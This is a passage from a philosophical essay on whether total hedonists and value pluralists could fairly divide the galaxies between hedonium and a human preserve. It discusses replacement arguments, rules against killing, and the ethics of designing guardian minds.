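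The preserve might be the result of a threat. If humanity has a claim to all the galaxies, a hedonist who offers to spare one of them in exchange for the rest is behaving like Alice. If nobody has a claim to the empty galaxies, she is only agreeing to leave people alone, which they may have been entitled to anyway. We can't say whether either side has gained unless we know what each could fairly expect without a deal.

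### When hedonium is worse than nothing

The pluralists discussed so far give hedonium a low score but still prefer it to an empty galaxy. A third kind of pluralist might think it is bad. She might see it as degrading minds that could have been much more, or as vandalism on the largest possible scale. She objects to its existing anywhere, however far away.

Even a very slight objection to hedonium can make her reject the bargain. Suppose she values a galaxy of rich lives at 1 and a galaxy of hedonium at minus one billionth. The other 20 billion galaxies are then together worth −20, so the whole bargain is worth −19, and she would prefer extinction. She can accept the bargain only if a galaxy of hedonium is less than one twenty-billionth as bad as her own galaxy is good.

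A hedonist would ask who suffers. The pluralist could reply that it is bad for vandals to destroy an uninhabited forest even though nobody suffers. This view is coherent, but the usual arguments against hedonium don't support it. The oyster's life and the experience machine show at most that a life of pleasure alone lacks something, which doesn't make it worse than no life at all. A father who is sorry that his daughter will spend her life watching the same one-minute film needn't think it would be better if she had never been born.

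Someone who does hold the view might accept hedonium if it were designed differently. If she objects that the minds understand nothing, the hedonist could give up a little pleasure to let them understand something. If she objects to any artificial use of the stars, the two have nothing to negotiate, and she might try to ban hedonium. Forethought warns that majority rule could allow such a ban even if the majority cared only slightly and the minority cared enormously.

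### Replacing the people who exist

As far as anyone knows, everybody alive is in the Milky Way, so the preserve would spare them all. Total hedonism seems to recommend replacing them, even if they already live in a paradise and their replacements would have only slightly more well-being in total. Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of this kind of objection. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) uses this kind of objection to defend negative utilitarianism and considers three kinds of reply.

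A utilitarian could say that replacement isn't so terrible. Knutsson quotes the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hopes that wiser and happier beings will take our place and imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Tännsjö thinks we should step down in favour of such successors if we could create them. But Knutsson acknowledges that Tännsjö may have a peaceful and gradual change in mind. Many people could accept a last generation that chose to have no children and died of old age. A total hedonist can prefer this to killing only if it leads to more pleasure despite the delay.

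The utilitarian could also say that killing everyone would rarely be the best option in practice. Other people would resist, and a failed attempt might fill space with suffering instead of pleasure. Utilitarians can also achieve more by cooperating with people who hold other views. Knutsson agrees that these considerations matter, but he thinks they help negative utilitarians about as much. The considerations would also weaken if someone became powerful enough not to need anyone's help.

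He describes a stranger argument that might give even an all-powerful hedonist a reason to leave the preserve alone. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who reason much as she does. Her decision to wipe out a civilization would be evidence that some of them will wipe out things she values, and her decision to spare one would be evidence of similar restraint on their part. But the argument depends on a controversial theory of rational choice and on guesses about aliens whom nobody will ever meet.

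Finally, a utilitarian could point out that people usually do more good by following firm rules, such as a rule against killing, than by calculating the best act each time. Knutsson replies that this doesn't change which act is right. If killing everyone would produce the most well-being, utilitarianism still implies that somebody would be right to do it, even if it is good that most people never could. And if calculating is ever justified, it surely is when the stakes are this high.

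These replies give a hedonist good practical reasons not to kill anyone, but none of them makes the killing wrong in itself. To call it wrong in itself, she has to give up the premise that we should always choose the best outcome.

### A better world and a permitted act

She can do this and remain a hedonist about value, just as a surgeon can believe it would be better for five people to survive than one, yet refuse to kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others.

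A rule against killing would protect people, but not necessarily a whole galaxy. The Milky Way has about 200 billion stars, and everyone we know of lives near one of them. A right to life might require the hedonist to leave people the solar system and enough resources to survive. To claim the rest, people would need some other argument, such as ownership or a promise from the hedonist. Shulman and Bostrom note that many non-utilitarian theories treat giving away one's own property as generous but not required, and taking someone else's as forbidden. These theories would protect the preserve if it already belonged to humanity, but nobody owns a galaxy yet.

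An arrangement that looks fair in advance can also require questionable acts later. Hedonium minds may be too simple to honour an agreement, so more complex minds would have to guard the border. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be acceptable to design these guardians to reliably support humanity's privileges. Two points in favour are that societies already protect minorities who are expensive to support, and that the guardians would endorse the arrangement. But many people would object to genetically engineering children to approve of the existing division of property, and it isn't obvious why the guardians should be different.

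A pluralist could face the hedonist's problem in reverse. Suppose the hedonium already exists, and she is sure that rich lives would be a far better use of the same galaxies. To make room for those lives, she would have to end an enormous number of blissful minds. If it is wrong to kill people to replace them with something better, perhaps this is wrong too.

Whether a rule against killing protects the hedonium depends on what makes killing wrong. If killing is wrong because it takes away a happy future, the hedonium has at least as strong a claim to protection as the people in the preserve. But if it is wrong because it destroys someone's plans and relationships, the hedonium's minds, which have no memories and don't think about the future, may have no such claim. The pluralist could then dismantle them without breaking the rule that protects her.
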